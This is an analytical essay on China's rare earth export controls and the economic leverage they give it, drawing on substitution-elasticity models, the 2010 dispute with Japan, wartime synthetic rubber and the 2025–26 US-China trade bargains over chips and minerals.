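The idea that dependence gives one country power over another goes back to Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Hirschman had in mind the economic pressure Germany put on its neighbours before the Second World War. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, trace his argument to a disagreement with Adam Smith. Smith thought free trade would spread a country's commerce across many small channels, so that it need not fear losing any one of them. Hirschman replied that free trade can still leave a country dependent on a few large partners, who can exploit this. In Clayton and colleagues'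 modern version, a threat to withhold an input works when the buyer has little or nothing to replace it with, either because the technology requires that input or because the country making the threat controls the whole supply.

A standard economic model of how buyers choose between suppliers turns this into a formula. Let s be the input's share of a product's cost, and w the share of that input that comes from the supplier who cuts it off. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between suppliers, a measure of how easily buyers can replace one with another. If σ is above 1, losing the supplier raises the product's cost by roughly

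s × ln(1 ÷ (1 − w)) ÷ (σ − 1).

In this model, losing the supplier multiplies the input's effective price by 1 ÷ (1 − w), raised to the power 1 ÷ (σ − 1). The effective price includes the trouble of using products that suit the buyer less well. The logarithm of the price multiplier, times s, is the proportional rise in the cost of the finished product.

Suppose that s is 0.1%, w is 90% and σ is 3. The cost share is realistic, since Bogmans and colleagues estimate that rare earths and magnets make up 0.16% of what American car factories spend on inputs, and 0.09% for light trucks. The effective price of the material slightly more than triples. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, and half of that is 1.15, so the product's cost rises by 0.115%, or $46 on a $40,000 car, if the manufacturer uses less of the material as its price goes up. If the manufacturer has to use the same amount, the cost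 rises by 0.22%, which is still very little.

The next table keeps s at 0.1% and varies the other two numbers.

| Share of the input cut off (w) | Cost increase if σ = 1.1 | Cost increase if σ = 1.5 | Cost increase if σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.9% | 0.38% | 0.09% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 0.46% | 0.12% |
| 95% | 3.0% | 0.60% | 0.15% |
| 99% | 4.6% | 0.92% | 0.23% |

Increasing control from 85% to 95% of supply raises the damage by more than half, at any value of σ. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses a much fuller model of the world economy, measuring a country's power over another from spending shares and elasticities, and also finds that power rises disproportionately as control approaches 100%. The last few per cent of supply matter so much because they give a medium-sized country another source. In *International Power* (2025),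 a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, leverage also grows with the share of imports that comes from the coercing country and shrinks as the trade elasticity rises.

The value of w should be the supplier's share of what the rival buys, which can differ considerably from its share of world production. China uses many of its own magnets. Assuming that China consumes 60% of world output at each stage, Bogmans and colleagues calculate that other countries depend on it for 90% of their separated heavy rare earths but only 72.5% of their magnets made with those elements. Using 72.5% reduces the cost increase in the example from 0.115% to 0.065%.

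The burden is much heavier for magnet makers, one step up the supply chain. Rare earths make up around 40% of the cost of a magnet, so the same cut-off would raise a magnet maker's costs by more than half. Car makers could easily pay the higher price, but a magnet factory outside China will fail if its customers can still buy Chinese magnets at the old price. A government that restricts the metals but keeps selling the magnets can therefore hurt foreign magnet makers without stopping any car plants.

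### When no substitute arrives in time

The formula makes the problem look trivial because it assumes that the remaining producers can replace the lost supply without raising their prices. With 90% of supply gone, they would have to sell ten times as much as before. They might be able to do that at the same prices given enough years to build refineries, but they can't in the first few months.

At the other extreme, a product needs a fixed amount of the input and nothing can replace it, so output falls in proportion to supply. If a motor needs 500 grams of magnet and the factory loses 90% of its magnet supply, it makes 90% fewer motors once its stocks run out, whatever share of the motor's cost the magnets make up. The same cut in supply can therefore add about 0.1% to the cost of a product or remove 90% of its output, depending on how far buyers can replace the input or use less of it in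 the time they have.

Bogmans and colleagues estimate the effects in both situations by simulating the loss of 80% of a country's rare earths and magnets. Their key parameter is the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and other inputs, such as the copper and steel in a motor that works without magnets. This differs from σ, which applies to suppliers of the same material. They consider 0.015 realistic for the first year and 0.8 realistic after five years or more.

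| Effect of losing 80% of rare earths and magnets | Under one year (elasticity 0.015) | Over five years (elasticity 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| US GDP | −1.5% | Close to zero |
| German GDP | −1.2% | Close to zero |
| Japanese GDP | −1.8% | Close to zero |
| US motor vehicle output | −9% | −0.07% |

Nearly all the short-run loss in the model comes from the lack of a ready substitute for rare earths, a small input. With rare earths hard to replace and every other input easy to replace, the model still produced about 97% of that loss.

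The short-run figures may understate the damage. At an elasticity of 0.015, the paper's production function implies that a car industry that lost 80% of its rare earths but kept all its other inputs would lose about three-quarters of its output, far more than the published 9%. Rationing could reduce the loss by sending the remaining magnets to the most valuable uses, but cars and light trucks already use so many magnets that this would not help the car industry much. For a country racing to build machines, the fall in motor and vehicle output also matters more than the fall in GDP, which is mostly services.

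Sceptics strongly object that the IEA's USD 6.5 trillion figure assumes no adjustment at all. Those who hold the view reply that adjustment takes years. Chatham House's *China’s new restrictions on rare earth exports send a stark warning* (2025) estimates that building a network of mines, smelters and processors outside Chinese control will take several years. The IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) puts the average lead time for a newly announced rare earth mine at around eight years. Rhodium Group uses the eight-year figure to argue that China will keep substantial leverage until at least the end of the decade. The IEA also warns that China's controls on processing equipment, now suspended, could make adjustment take longer.

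The eight-year average is weaker evidence than Rhodium Group suggests, because it describes new mines, and China's hold is strongest in refining and magnet making. A company can add a circuit to an existing plant or redesign a motor without opening a mine. After China's 2010 export quotas, manufacturers abroad learned to use less rare earth per product. But all of these remedies take longer than a few weeks. The case that a nearly complete cut-off would damage a rival is therefore strong for the first year and weakens each year after that, unless the rival's industry is growing so fast that one lost year decides the race.

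## The view that the leverage weakens once it is used

Critics of the long-squeeze argument say that a supplier weakens its leverage by using it, because restricting the material raises its price abroad. Buyers then use less of it and pay engineers to find designs that need none, while mines and refineries in other countries become worth opening.

### Why time favours the buyer

In *What exactly is the panic in Critical Minerals about?*, Parsons, de Vanssay and Zhang (2026) use oil as their model. In October 1973, Arab producers began a five-month embargo on the United States that drove the price of oil from $2.90 to $11.65 a barrel. The share of American oil imports supplied by OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, fell from nearly 70% in the 1970s to a low of about 37% in the early 1980s, mainly because of new offshore fields.

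Economists measure these responses with price elasticities: the percentage change in the quantity demanded or supplied when the price changes by 1%. Parsons and colleagues quote estimates for American oil demand of 0.05 in the short run and 0.45 in the long run, ignoring the minus sign. For American natural gas supply the figures are 0.11 and 0.50. Careful estimates for critical minerals are scarce, but these are enough to show how much time matters. Suppose a supplier withdraws a share c of the market, the demand elasticity is d, and the other producers' supply elasticity is e. The price then has to rise by a factor of

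(1 ÷ (1 − c)) raised to the power 1 ÷ (d + e).

Losing 20% of supply quadruples the price under the short-run numbers but raises it only 26% under the long-run numbers. If the supplier withdraws 90%, no price buyers could pay would balance the market at first, and even under the long-run numbers the price would be eleven times as high as before. Supply elasticities keep rising over longer periods, and with an elasticity of 6, the highest that Parsons and colleagues quote, the price would rise about 40%. The leverage from a partial restriction therefore weakens within a few years, but the leverage from a nearly complete one weakens only after new producers have had a long time to build.

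Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy who had recently worked in government, applied the argument to rare earths in *Tough Rocks*, an essay published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional days after China announced its October 2025 controls. "Supply is elastic", he wrote, borrowing the phrase from the economist Tyler Cowen. His example is face masks in 2020, when health officials expected a shortage to last years but manufacturers ended it in months. The comparison understates how hard it is to expand rare earth supply, because a refinery needs hundreds of tanks and staff who know the right settings for its ore, while a mask factory needs a few simple machines.

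Ball doubts that private firms will build a new supply chain alone, because prices are volatile and China has deliberately flooded the market to deter competitors. He therefore wants price floors, under which the government pays a producer the difference when the market price falls below a set level. Parsons and colleagues consider most government support wasteful, except for a few military uses. Ball also expects China to keep its rules broad but enforce them loosely enough to discourage new suppliers. If he is right, the high prices that should attract new producers may never last long enough to pay for a plant.

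### The 2010 dispute with Japan

The main historical test began on 7 September 2010, when a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan detained the captain and extended his detention on 19 September. Two days later, Japanese companies began reporting that rare earth shipments from China had stopped. Japan released the captain on 25 September. Chinese customs offices let some shipments through a few days later, but traders reported delays until mid-November, including some for cargoes bound for the United States and Europe.

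China denied that it had imposed an embargo, and scholars still disagree about whether it did. In *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, Wang, Cook and Teixeira cite a Japanese government survey from late September in which all 31 firms in the rare earth trade reported obstacles to exports. An executive at a manufacturer in China told the newspaper Asahi that customs officials had ordered a halt until the 29th.

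Alastair Iain Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, found little sign of the embargo in Japanese customs data and concluded that if there was one, it was "a very ragged one". He tracked imports of six categories of rare earths at Japan's four main ports, which gave him 24 figures a month. An order from Beijing should have pushed nearly all of them down together. Instead, 46% rose from August to September, 17% from September to October, and 41% from October to November.

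The September figures are weak evidence because most of that month's cargoes had left China before the 21st. October is a better test, and 83% of that month's figures did not rise. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, add that Japan's normal purchases were so small that one ship carrying some smuggled material could have covered much of them. They believe China did try to interrupt exports. A real but leaky stoppage at customs best fits both the survey and the trade data, though nobody outside the Chinese government knows who ordered it.

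China's cut to its rare earth export quota probably did more to raise prices. In July 2010, two months before the collision, China had reduced the quota for the second half of the year by 72%. Ifri, a French research institute, put the quota for the whole year at just over 30,000 tonnes, 40% less than in 2009. China raised export taxes on some products in January 2011 and introduced quotas on rare earth alloys that May. Prices peaked in mid to late 2011, after rising tenfold for terbium and europium and 45-fold for cerium, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025). Cerium's price probably rose most because the quotas limited weight and cerium is one of the cheapest rare earths, so exporters preferred to fill their quotas with more valuable elements.

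In March 2012 the United States, joined by Japan, the European Union and Canada, challenged the restrictions at the World Trade Organization (WTO). China argued that it was conserving an exhaustible resource. The WTO ruled against it in 2014, after a panel found that the quotas served industrial policy, and China dropped them in 2015. It replaced them with licences. *China, Rare Earths and 'Weaponized Interdependence'*, from the Institute of Geoeconomics, describes these as a way for China to keep control of supply.

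By 2015 prices had been falling for more than three years, so the ruling did not end the crisis. Alfaro and colleagues attribute the fall partly to innovation that reduced demand and partly to extra supply, mainly from China relaxing its restrictions but also from new producers. But the end of the quotas cannot explain a decline that began in 2011. Human Progress' *China’s Rare Earths Aren’t as Rare as You Think* emphasises earlier causes: smuggling through neighbouring countries, refineries switching catalysts, and magnet makers changing their alloys to use less of the rare earths.

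### How Japan adjusted

Gholz and Hughes chose this episode because sanctions looked especially likely to work. One country dominated production, and Japan was a major buyer with few other suppliers. In their theory, the harm a sanction does depends on how concentrated the sellers are, the target's share of world purchases, and how easily the target's firms can adjust. They found that Japanese firms adjusted well enough to avoid most of the harm.

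Hoarding made the adjustment less smooth. Santoku, a Japanese rare earth company, had stored a year's supply of grinding waste from magnet factories instead of recycling it, and its customers asked it to build up two years' supply. Hoarding like this worsens the first months of a shortage, then makes prices fall faster once buyers feel safe and stop adding to their stocks.

Gholz and Hughes acknowledge that the embargo may have failed because China never fully committed to it. China also ended it after the captain's return, so Japan's manufacturers never had to survive a long stoppage. The case is better evidence about the effects of high prices, which lasted for years, than about the effects of a complete cut-off.

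In 2011 Japan also invested $250 million in another supplier, Lynas, an Australian company with a mine at Mount Weld, according to CSIS's *China’s Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* (2026). Lynas began making light rare earth oxides in Malaysia in 2013, when prices were already well below their peak, and Japanese investors had to rescue it in 2016.

Japan bought 82% of its imported rare earths directly from China in 2010, according to Ifri (2012). CSIS puts China's share of Japan's rare earth metal imports at 63% in 2024, though the two figures may not cover the same products. Another 32% came from Vietnam, but it is unclear how much Japanese-owned plants there depend on Chinese feedstock.

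RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, finds that Japan has reduced its reliance on light rare earths, but China still refines more than 99% of heavy ones, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China’s latest rare earth export restrictions*. Reuters' *China cuts Japan off from some materials amid diplomatic spat* (2026) reports that Chinese exports of dysprosium and terbium to Japan stopped for months when the dispute over Taiwan broke out. After fifteen years of diversification, Japan still had no other source of these metals, which its heat-resistant magnets need.

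### Innovation abroad

Alfaro and colleagues tested the stronger claim that China's restrictions helped the foreign industries they would be expected to hurt. They first measured each industry's exposure, or sensitivity. For each rare earth, they multiplied the value an industry needs, directly and through its suppliers, by a score from 0 to 100 for how hard that element is to replace, then added up the results. An industry that needs dysprosium for motors therefore counts as more exposed than one that spends the same amount on rare earths for nickel-metal hydride batteries, which lithium-ion batteries can replace.

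They then compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010, a method called difference-in-differences. To measure innovation, they collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths or related technologies and had a language model pick out those for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them. To measure trade, they used the exports of the 50 largest economies from 2002 to 2018. They controlled for each industry's usual level in a country and for shocks that hit a whole country in a given year.

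Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4% more of these patents after 2010. Its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, or about 3% in total by 2018. In China, both effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The export gain was largest in Japan, while the American estimate was small and also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

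Growing demand for batteries and electric cars could also explain why the exposed industries did better, since storage batteries are the most rare-earth-intensive industry in the data. Alfaro and colleagues therefore also compared each foreign industry with the same industry in China, which removes the effect of any worldwide boom in its products, and the exposed industries still did better.

These results compare industries with each other, so they would look the same if the restrictions had hurt every industry and the exposed ones had recovered better. To estimate the total effect, Alfaro and colleagues use a model of world trade. They represent the restrictions as an export tax that makes rare earths three times as expensive abroad as in China. They run the model once with technology fixed and once with firms free to redirect their research.

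| Change in consumption | Technology fixed | Firms redirect research |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.039% | −0.009% |
| Europe | −0.076% | −0.021% |
| Japan | −0.047% | −0.012% |
| China | +0.120% | +0.030% |

Innovation removes about three-quarters of the loss abroad and three-quarters of China's gain. But all these effects are tiny, partly because a tax is much milder than a refusal to sell. A buyer facing a tripled price can still get as much dysprosium as it will pay for. The model also describes the long run. Its elasticity of substitution between rare earths and labour in transport equipment is 0.77, close to the long-run value that Bogmans and colleagues use. Their model also shows almost no loss after five years, but a much larger one in the first year.

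The surge in rare earth patents also ended after 2015, once China had lifted its quotas. A government that relaxes a restriction early can therefore expect some of the research that the restriction prompted to stop.

### After prices fell

Lower rare earth prices ended the crisis but also ruined the main American attempt to reduce dependence on China. Molycorp acquired the Mountain Pass mine in 2009, but new supply took several years and the mine ran below its planned capacity. By then prices had collapsed, and Molycorp went bankrupt. When the mine restarted in 2018, a Chinese rare earth company held a minority stake in its new owner.

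Lynas faced the same prices and mined a similar ore, rich in light rare earths, but survived with help from Japanese backers who wanted a second source of supply. Two companies are a small sample, and they differed in more than their owners. Still, the contrast supports Ball's case for price floors more than his optimism about how quickly supply responds.

Mining spread to other countries. The Cato Institute's *Global Industry Will Outmaneuver China's Rare Earth Export Controls* puts China's share of rare earths at about 70% by 2014, down from over 90%. The USGS figure for mining in 2025 is 69%, so on these figures the shift went no further in the following decade. Magnet making became more concentrated in China, whose share rose from about half in 2005 to 94% in 2024. RUSI (2026), a London defence institute, describes China's control over its rare earth supply chain, from mines to magnets,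 as unprecedented and finds that it has grown over the past 15 years.

Buyers adjust faster where another source already exists. When China restricted tungsten exports to Japan in 2026, Japanese toolmakers avoided an immediate halt in production by drawing on stocks and reprocessed scrap from the United States, according to 9DASHLINE's *China’s tungsten export controls on Japan are backfiring*. Sumitomo Electric still raised the prices of some cutting tools by up to 60%. Dysprosium buyers can't draw on a scrap trade of that size.

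Short restrictions thus seem to preserve China's position. Prices fall before a new plant has paid for itself, the plant closes, and China can restrict exports again later. But holding back a rival's industry for years would take a long restriction, which gives new producers time to establish themselves. Losing market share to them would matter less to a government that expected a race to be over in three years, because it would have little reason to protect its share in year ten.

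### Synthetic rubber, 1942–45

In early 1942 Japan conquered Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, which had supplied about 90% of America's natural rubber, and it was not going to let shipments resume. American factories had been using more than 600,000 tons of rubber a year, but the country made only about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941.

In September 1942, a presidential committee led by the financier Bernard Baruch estimated that US supplies of natural rubber would fall 211,000 tons short of essential needs through the end of 1943. The country had held 578,000 tons at the start of July 1942 and expected to import another 53,000 by the end of 1943. The armed forces and other essential users would need 842,000 tons over that period, even with no new tyres for private cars.

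The government closed the gap by spending about $700 million on some 50 plants, which private companies ran for it. It had the companies share their patents and make one standard rubber from butadiene and styrene. Output rose from about 22,000 tons in 1942 to 230,000 in 1943 and 750,000 in 1944. To save tyres in the meantime, Washington rationed petrol nationwide from December 1942.

The United States had ample synthetic rubber about two years after the plantations were lost, whereas the IEA gives eight years for a new rare earth mine. But the Americans had some luck, because German chemists had worked out the process before the war and the United States had plenty of the raw materials, oil and grain alcohol. A country that lost its dysprosium today could build refineries at wartime speed and still lack heavy rare earth ore to process. That shortage would be a problem unless its engineers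 had found a motor that doesn't need dysprosium.

The government also kept most of the rubber plants until 1955, so the return of cheap natural rubber after the war could not bankrupt them as falling prices later bankrupted Molycorp. Government ownership solved the problem of lasting dependence, but it did not shorten the first two years. In an industrial explosion with a doubling time of one year, a rival that kept its supplies would quadruple its output in those two years.

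## The view that the leverage buys concessions rather than delay

In November 2025 China suspended its two harshest mineral measures against the United States in return for relief from American restrictions. The gallium and germanium ban had lasted eleven months, and most of the October 2025 package had not yet taken effect. A government that wanted to slow American industry for years would have kept both in force. Some analysts therefore see mineral controls mainly as a bargaining chip and a deterrent. Each country can badly hurt the other, which limits what either dares to do.

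### Two countries that can hurt each other

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article in the journal *International Security*. The Japan Times (2025) describes it as America's use of critical nodes in the global economy to extend its power. World trade, payments and data pass through a few hubs, and a government that controls a hub can monitor the traffic or cut others off. China's export licences let it monitor shipments and cut off buyers.

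For years the United States was the main user of this kind of power. In his Foreign Affairs essay *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell dates a new age from June 2025, when the United States made a deal with China and began to learn what it is like to be the target. Edward Fishman, a former American sanctions official, argues that a country needs a near monopoly to exert such pressure, not just a leading market share. China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths by his figures, and America's Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips.

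The United States and its allies have other products to withhold. Three firms, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA, dominate chip-design software. The Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns, and Washington can restrict their export because they contain American technology. China's new airliner relies on Western engines. As with magnets, cutting off chips or machines would mainly stop the buyer from adding to what it already has.

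A threat can work without slowing anyone down. Suppose that Washington expects a new chip control to be worth b, that Beijing would retaliate with probability p, and that the retaliation would cost the United States c. Washington does better to hold back if

p × c > b.

In the IMF working paper's simulation, losing 80% of rare earths and magnets cut US GDP by 1.5%, or roughly $450 billion, in the first year. Even a one-in-five chance of that is an expected loss of $90 billion, so the chip control would have to be worth more than that to justify the risk. Beijing faces a similar calculation when it considers cutting off minerals, because it could lose access to American chips and software in return. A shortage only has to be painful for a year to win concessions, which is much easier to achieve than holding back an industry for a decade.

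### The bargains of 2025

At talks in Geneva on 10 and 11 May 2025, the two governments agreed to cut tariffs for 90 days. China also promised to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April. It renewed that promise in the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025). The promise did not name rare earths, though China had introduced its licences for seven of them on 4 April.

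China kept the licence requirement and approved applications slowly. American manufacturers began shutting down operations for lack of rare earths, and CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* describes the delay as leverage to bring Washington back to negotiations. Beijing also objected to export control guidance that the United States had issued in May, aimed at the AI chips of Huawei, China's leading chip designer.

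Washington then restricted sales of chip design software to China and vowed to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, Egypt Independent reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had also used aircraft parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics, as bargaining tools, according to Wccftech (2025). According to Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, officials did not seem to intend these curbs to last, or to defend them on national security grounds. Lutnick said China had "pulled out their card of these rare earth magnets", so the United States had to use leverage of its own.

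The negotiators met again in London on 9 June. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, expected that immediately after a handshake "any export controls from the U.S. will be eased" and China would release rare earths in volume. After the talks, Lutnick instead made the US easing conditional on China's approvals, saying that American restrictions would come down "when they approve the licenses". Fortune (2025) reported his remark and the view of Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, that it would be unprecedented for Washington to negotiate over its export controls.

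China described the same exchange. On 27 June MOFCOM said that it would approve qualifying export applications and that the United States would cancel a series of restrictions "accordingly" (The Washington Times, 2025). OODA Loop's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China* reports that in early July the US Commerce Department told the three design software firms that they no longer needed licences. This is the clearest trade of minerals for technology, because both governments announced it beforehand and Washington then lifted the restriction. But China only regained access to software that it had been able to buy until late May.

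The link is much less certain for the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market within earlier American limits. In April the United States began requiring licences for it, citing the risk that Chinese buyers would use it in a supercomputer. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it that licences would be granted. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Lutnick said the next day, according to Malay Mail (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025).

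Yet Bessent had told a Senate subcommittee in June that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). MOFCOM also contradicted Lutnick, saying on 18 July that Washington had already lifted the restrictions discussed in London and had approved the H20 on its own initiative, according to Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025). Both governments had reasons to slant their accounts. American officials faced angry lawmakers and could present the approval as a concession made in exchange for magnets, while Beijing was defending its licences as a security measure and would not have wanted to admit to trading them for chips.

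The two sides' measures matched more closely in the autumn. America's Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies, took effect on 29 September, according to *US trade deal with China update* (DLA Piper, 2025). China announced its October package ten days later. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, thought Beijing "must be assuming that Trump will capitulate", according to *The US is paying the price for complacency with China* (Browne, 2025).

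Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and each agreed to suspend his own side's measure. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists both suspensions as terms of a single deal, so the exchange is well documented. But the evidence that the Affiliates Rule provoked the October package is mostly timing. MOFCOM complained about the rule but did not call its package retaliation, and in ten days its officials could hardly have drafted a list that specifies refinery tanks by volume. They may have had the package ready and waited for an occasion to use it.

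### The truce in 2026

After Busan the White House said that China would issue general licences amounting to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". That did not happen. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, exports of heavy rare earths such as yttrium, dysprosium and terbium were still about half their level before the April 2025 controls, according to The Northern Miner's *Trump leaves Beijing with no rare earth deal confirmed*. By then the White House said only that China would address American concerns about shortages. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026) interprets this change in wording as implicit acceptance that the licensing system will stay.

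Delivering on its promises slowly preserves China's leverage, because Beijing still has concessions to hold back if Washington takes a tougher line. In AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, says of those promises, "They'll do it step by step."

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to extend the truce, but only to 10 January 2027. Bessent said they wanted to see whether they "could do a bigger deal", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Both sides put the extension into effect in November. Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that Washington extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule and of measures against Chinese shipping, and China extended its suspension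 of port fees and of restrictions on 27 American entities. China also extended the suspension of the October package to 10 January.

A week later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened US chip controls anyway, announcing a rule that requires licences to export advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Data centre operators also need licences to offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients, according to Ganglani's *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) puts the threshold for some of this access at 12 million on the US government's scale of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

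MOFCOM warned of countermeasures, but the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Five days later China extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, although letting the ban return was its most obvious way to retaliate with minerals. China's mineral leverage had failed to deter a significant chip control. It may still have kept Washington from going further, but controls that a government considered and dropped seldom appear in the public record.

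### What the bargaining is worth in an AI race

Chip controls are the main American means of slowing Chinese AI, so threatening a mineral embargo could help China more than imposing one, if the threat prevents those controls. Suppose that industry in both countries would double every year if each could buy what it needed, and that chip controls would lengthen China's doubling time to 15 months. Over three years, China's industry would grow 8-fold without the controls and 2^(36 ÷ 15), or 5.3-fold, with them, so avoiding them would leave it 1.5 times as large. An embargo would have to stop American growth completely for about seven months to gain China as much ground. The 15 months is only an assumption, but the example shows how a modest gain in speed compounds.

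China cannot fully use its leverage both to win concessions and to delay the United States. If it cut off magnets, Washington would have little reason to keep selling it chips and design software. The threat restrains Washington only while China keeps exporting the minerals, and those exports also supply the American buildout. A truce may therefore help both countries build faster, and China gains ground from it only if it needs American chips more than the United States needs Chinese magnets.

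So far there is little evidence that the bargains have sped up China's buildout much. An export approval adds no computing power until someone buys the chips, and within weeks of the H20 decision Chinese officials were discouraging firms from buying it. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. That would be a large concession if mineral leverage produced it, but the H200 is not on the White House's list of the Busan terms, so the connection is a guess.

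The precedent set by the H20 decision may matter more than any one chip. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said after the decision that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls a negotiable part of trade, and had "finally succeeded". He expected allies to wonder why they should restrict sales of chipmaking equipment if Washington was willing to trade away its restrictions. Looser Dutch or Japanese controls would help China make its own chips, and no later American decision could undo that help.

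China also wants concessions other than chips in exchange for its minerals. It has bargained over tariffs and port fees, and in Shenzhen Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan. If Beijing uses its leverage on these issues, it cannot count on using it again for chips.

In a takeoff, a year's shortage of magnets would cost a fast-growing economy more than it would today, which raises c. But b would rise too. If Washington came to believe that a lead in AI would soon be permanent, it might accept a severe shortage to deny China the chips, and the mineral threat could then fail when chips mattered most.

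### Reasons to doubt the bargains

American policy may have changed for reasons unrelated to magnets. Bessent called the H20 restriction a negotiating chip, but in the same interview he said Huawei already had an equivalent product, so a ban would mainly cost Nvidia sales. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had met Trump only days before the approval, and a letter from House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) cites a New York Times report on how he persuaded the president. By August Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to Fortune (2025). Any of these could have made the restriction seem less valuable to Washington, so that a weak threat, or none, would have been enough to get it lifted. This doubt hardly applies to the restriction on design software, because Washington imposed and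 lifted it within about six weeks while its officials openly tied it to rare earths.

A government can also create restrictions in order to trade them away, and it loses little by giving them up. The software curb looks like one of these, and Bessent's account suggests the H20 restriction was another. The London and Busan deals mainly removed technology restrictions that Washington had imposed in 2025, and left in place the core limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment built up since 2022. This evidence suggests that China can use its control of minerals to get new restrictions lifted more easily than old ones.

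Each threat also encourages the target to prepare for the next. After the October package, Browne described a reported $1 billion Pentagon stockpile of critical minerals and government stakes in several mining firms. American leverage weakens in the same way, because chip controls have driven Chinese investment in Huawei and other domestic suppliers. An opinion article in Gulf Times concludes that Washington should sell China more technology, because a China that relied on American chips would have more to lose by cutting off rare earths. That works only if Chinese firms stay dependent, and Beijing is spending heavily to end that dependence.

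If a government keeps suspending its threats, others may stop believing them. China's controls on Japan in 2026 reduce that risk because they showed that Beijing will actually restrict supplies to a major economy. But they did not show that restricting supplies wins concessions. The controls were still in force in late October, presumably because Tokyo had not given Beijing what it wanted.

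## The view that minerals would not limit an automated economy

A threat to withhold dysprosium wins concessions only if the other side expects the loss to hurt. Damon Binder, a researcher at the American grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates that an economy in which robots and AI do all the work could double its output in about a year, and that costlier metals would lengthen the doubling time by days or weeks. Binder studies growth rather than export controls, but if minerals matter this little, withholding them might seem a weak form of leverage in an industrial race.

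### How fast an economy can copy itself

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project America's 1950 steel needs to within a couple of percentage points. Binder takes the 2017 tables, which cover 398 industries, and adds figures for how much equipment and how many buildings each industry needs and how fast they wear out.

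From these he works out the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can keep growing if it puts all its output back into production. For example, an economy that makes only one kind of good might produce $100 worth a year, use up $50 of that as materials and energy, and spend $10 replacing what has worn out. That leaves $40 for new machines. If it takes $50 of machines to produce $100 a year, the stock of machines grows at a rate of 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8 a year. New machines start producing at once, so the growth compounds continuously and the economy doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.8 years, or about ten months.

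With many industries the same accounting becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Here x lists the output of every industry. A gives the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the goods it needs to replace worn-out capital, and K the capital it must have in place. The von Neumann rate is the largest g for which some mix of industries balances the equation.

If labour cost nothing and plants ran as they do now, Binder's growth rate would be 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 1.1 years. Robots and computers add little to the cost. With a robot body at $30,000 and every plant running around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, the rate is 0.79 a year and the doubling time is just under 11 months. Construction delays, costlier mining and a more expensive energy supply raise the doubling time to 1.2 years. If people also consumed a good part of the output, it would be a little over two years.

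These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, with construction at 19.5% of output (4.7% today) and machinery at 17.1% (1.1% today). Reaching that mix would take several years. The rates also describe what would be physically possible if machines could do all the work, which is a large assumption. In a forum post sharing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

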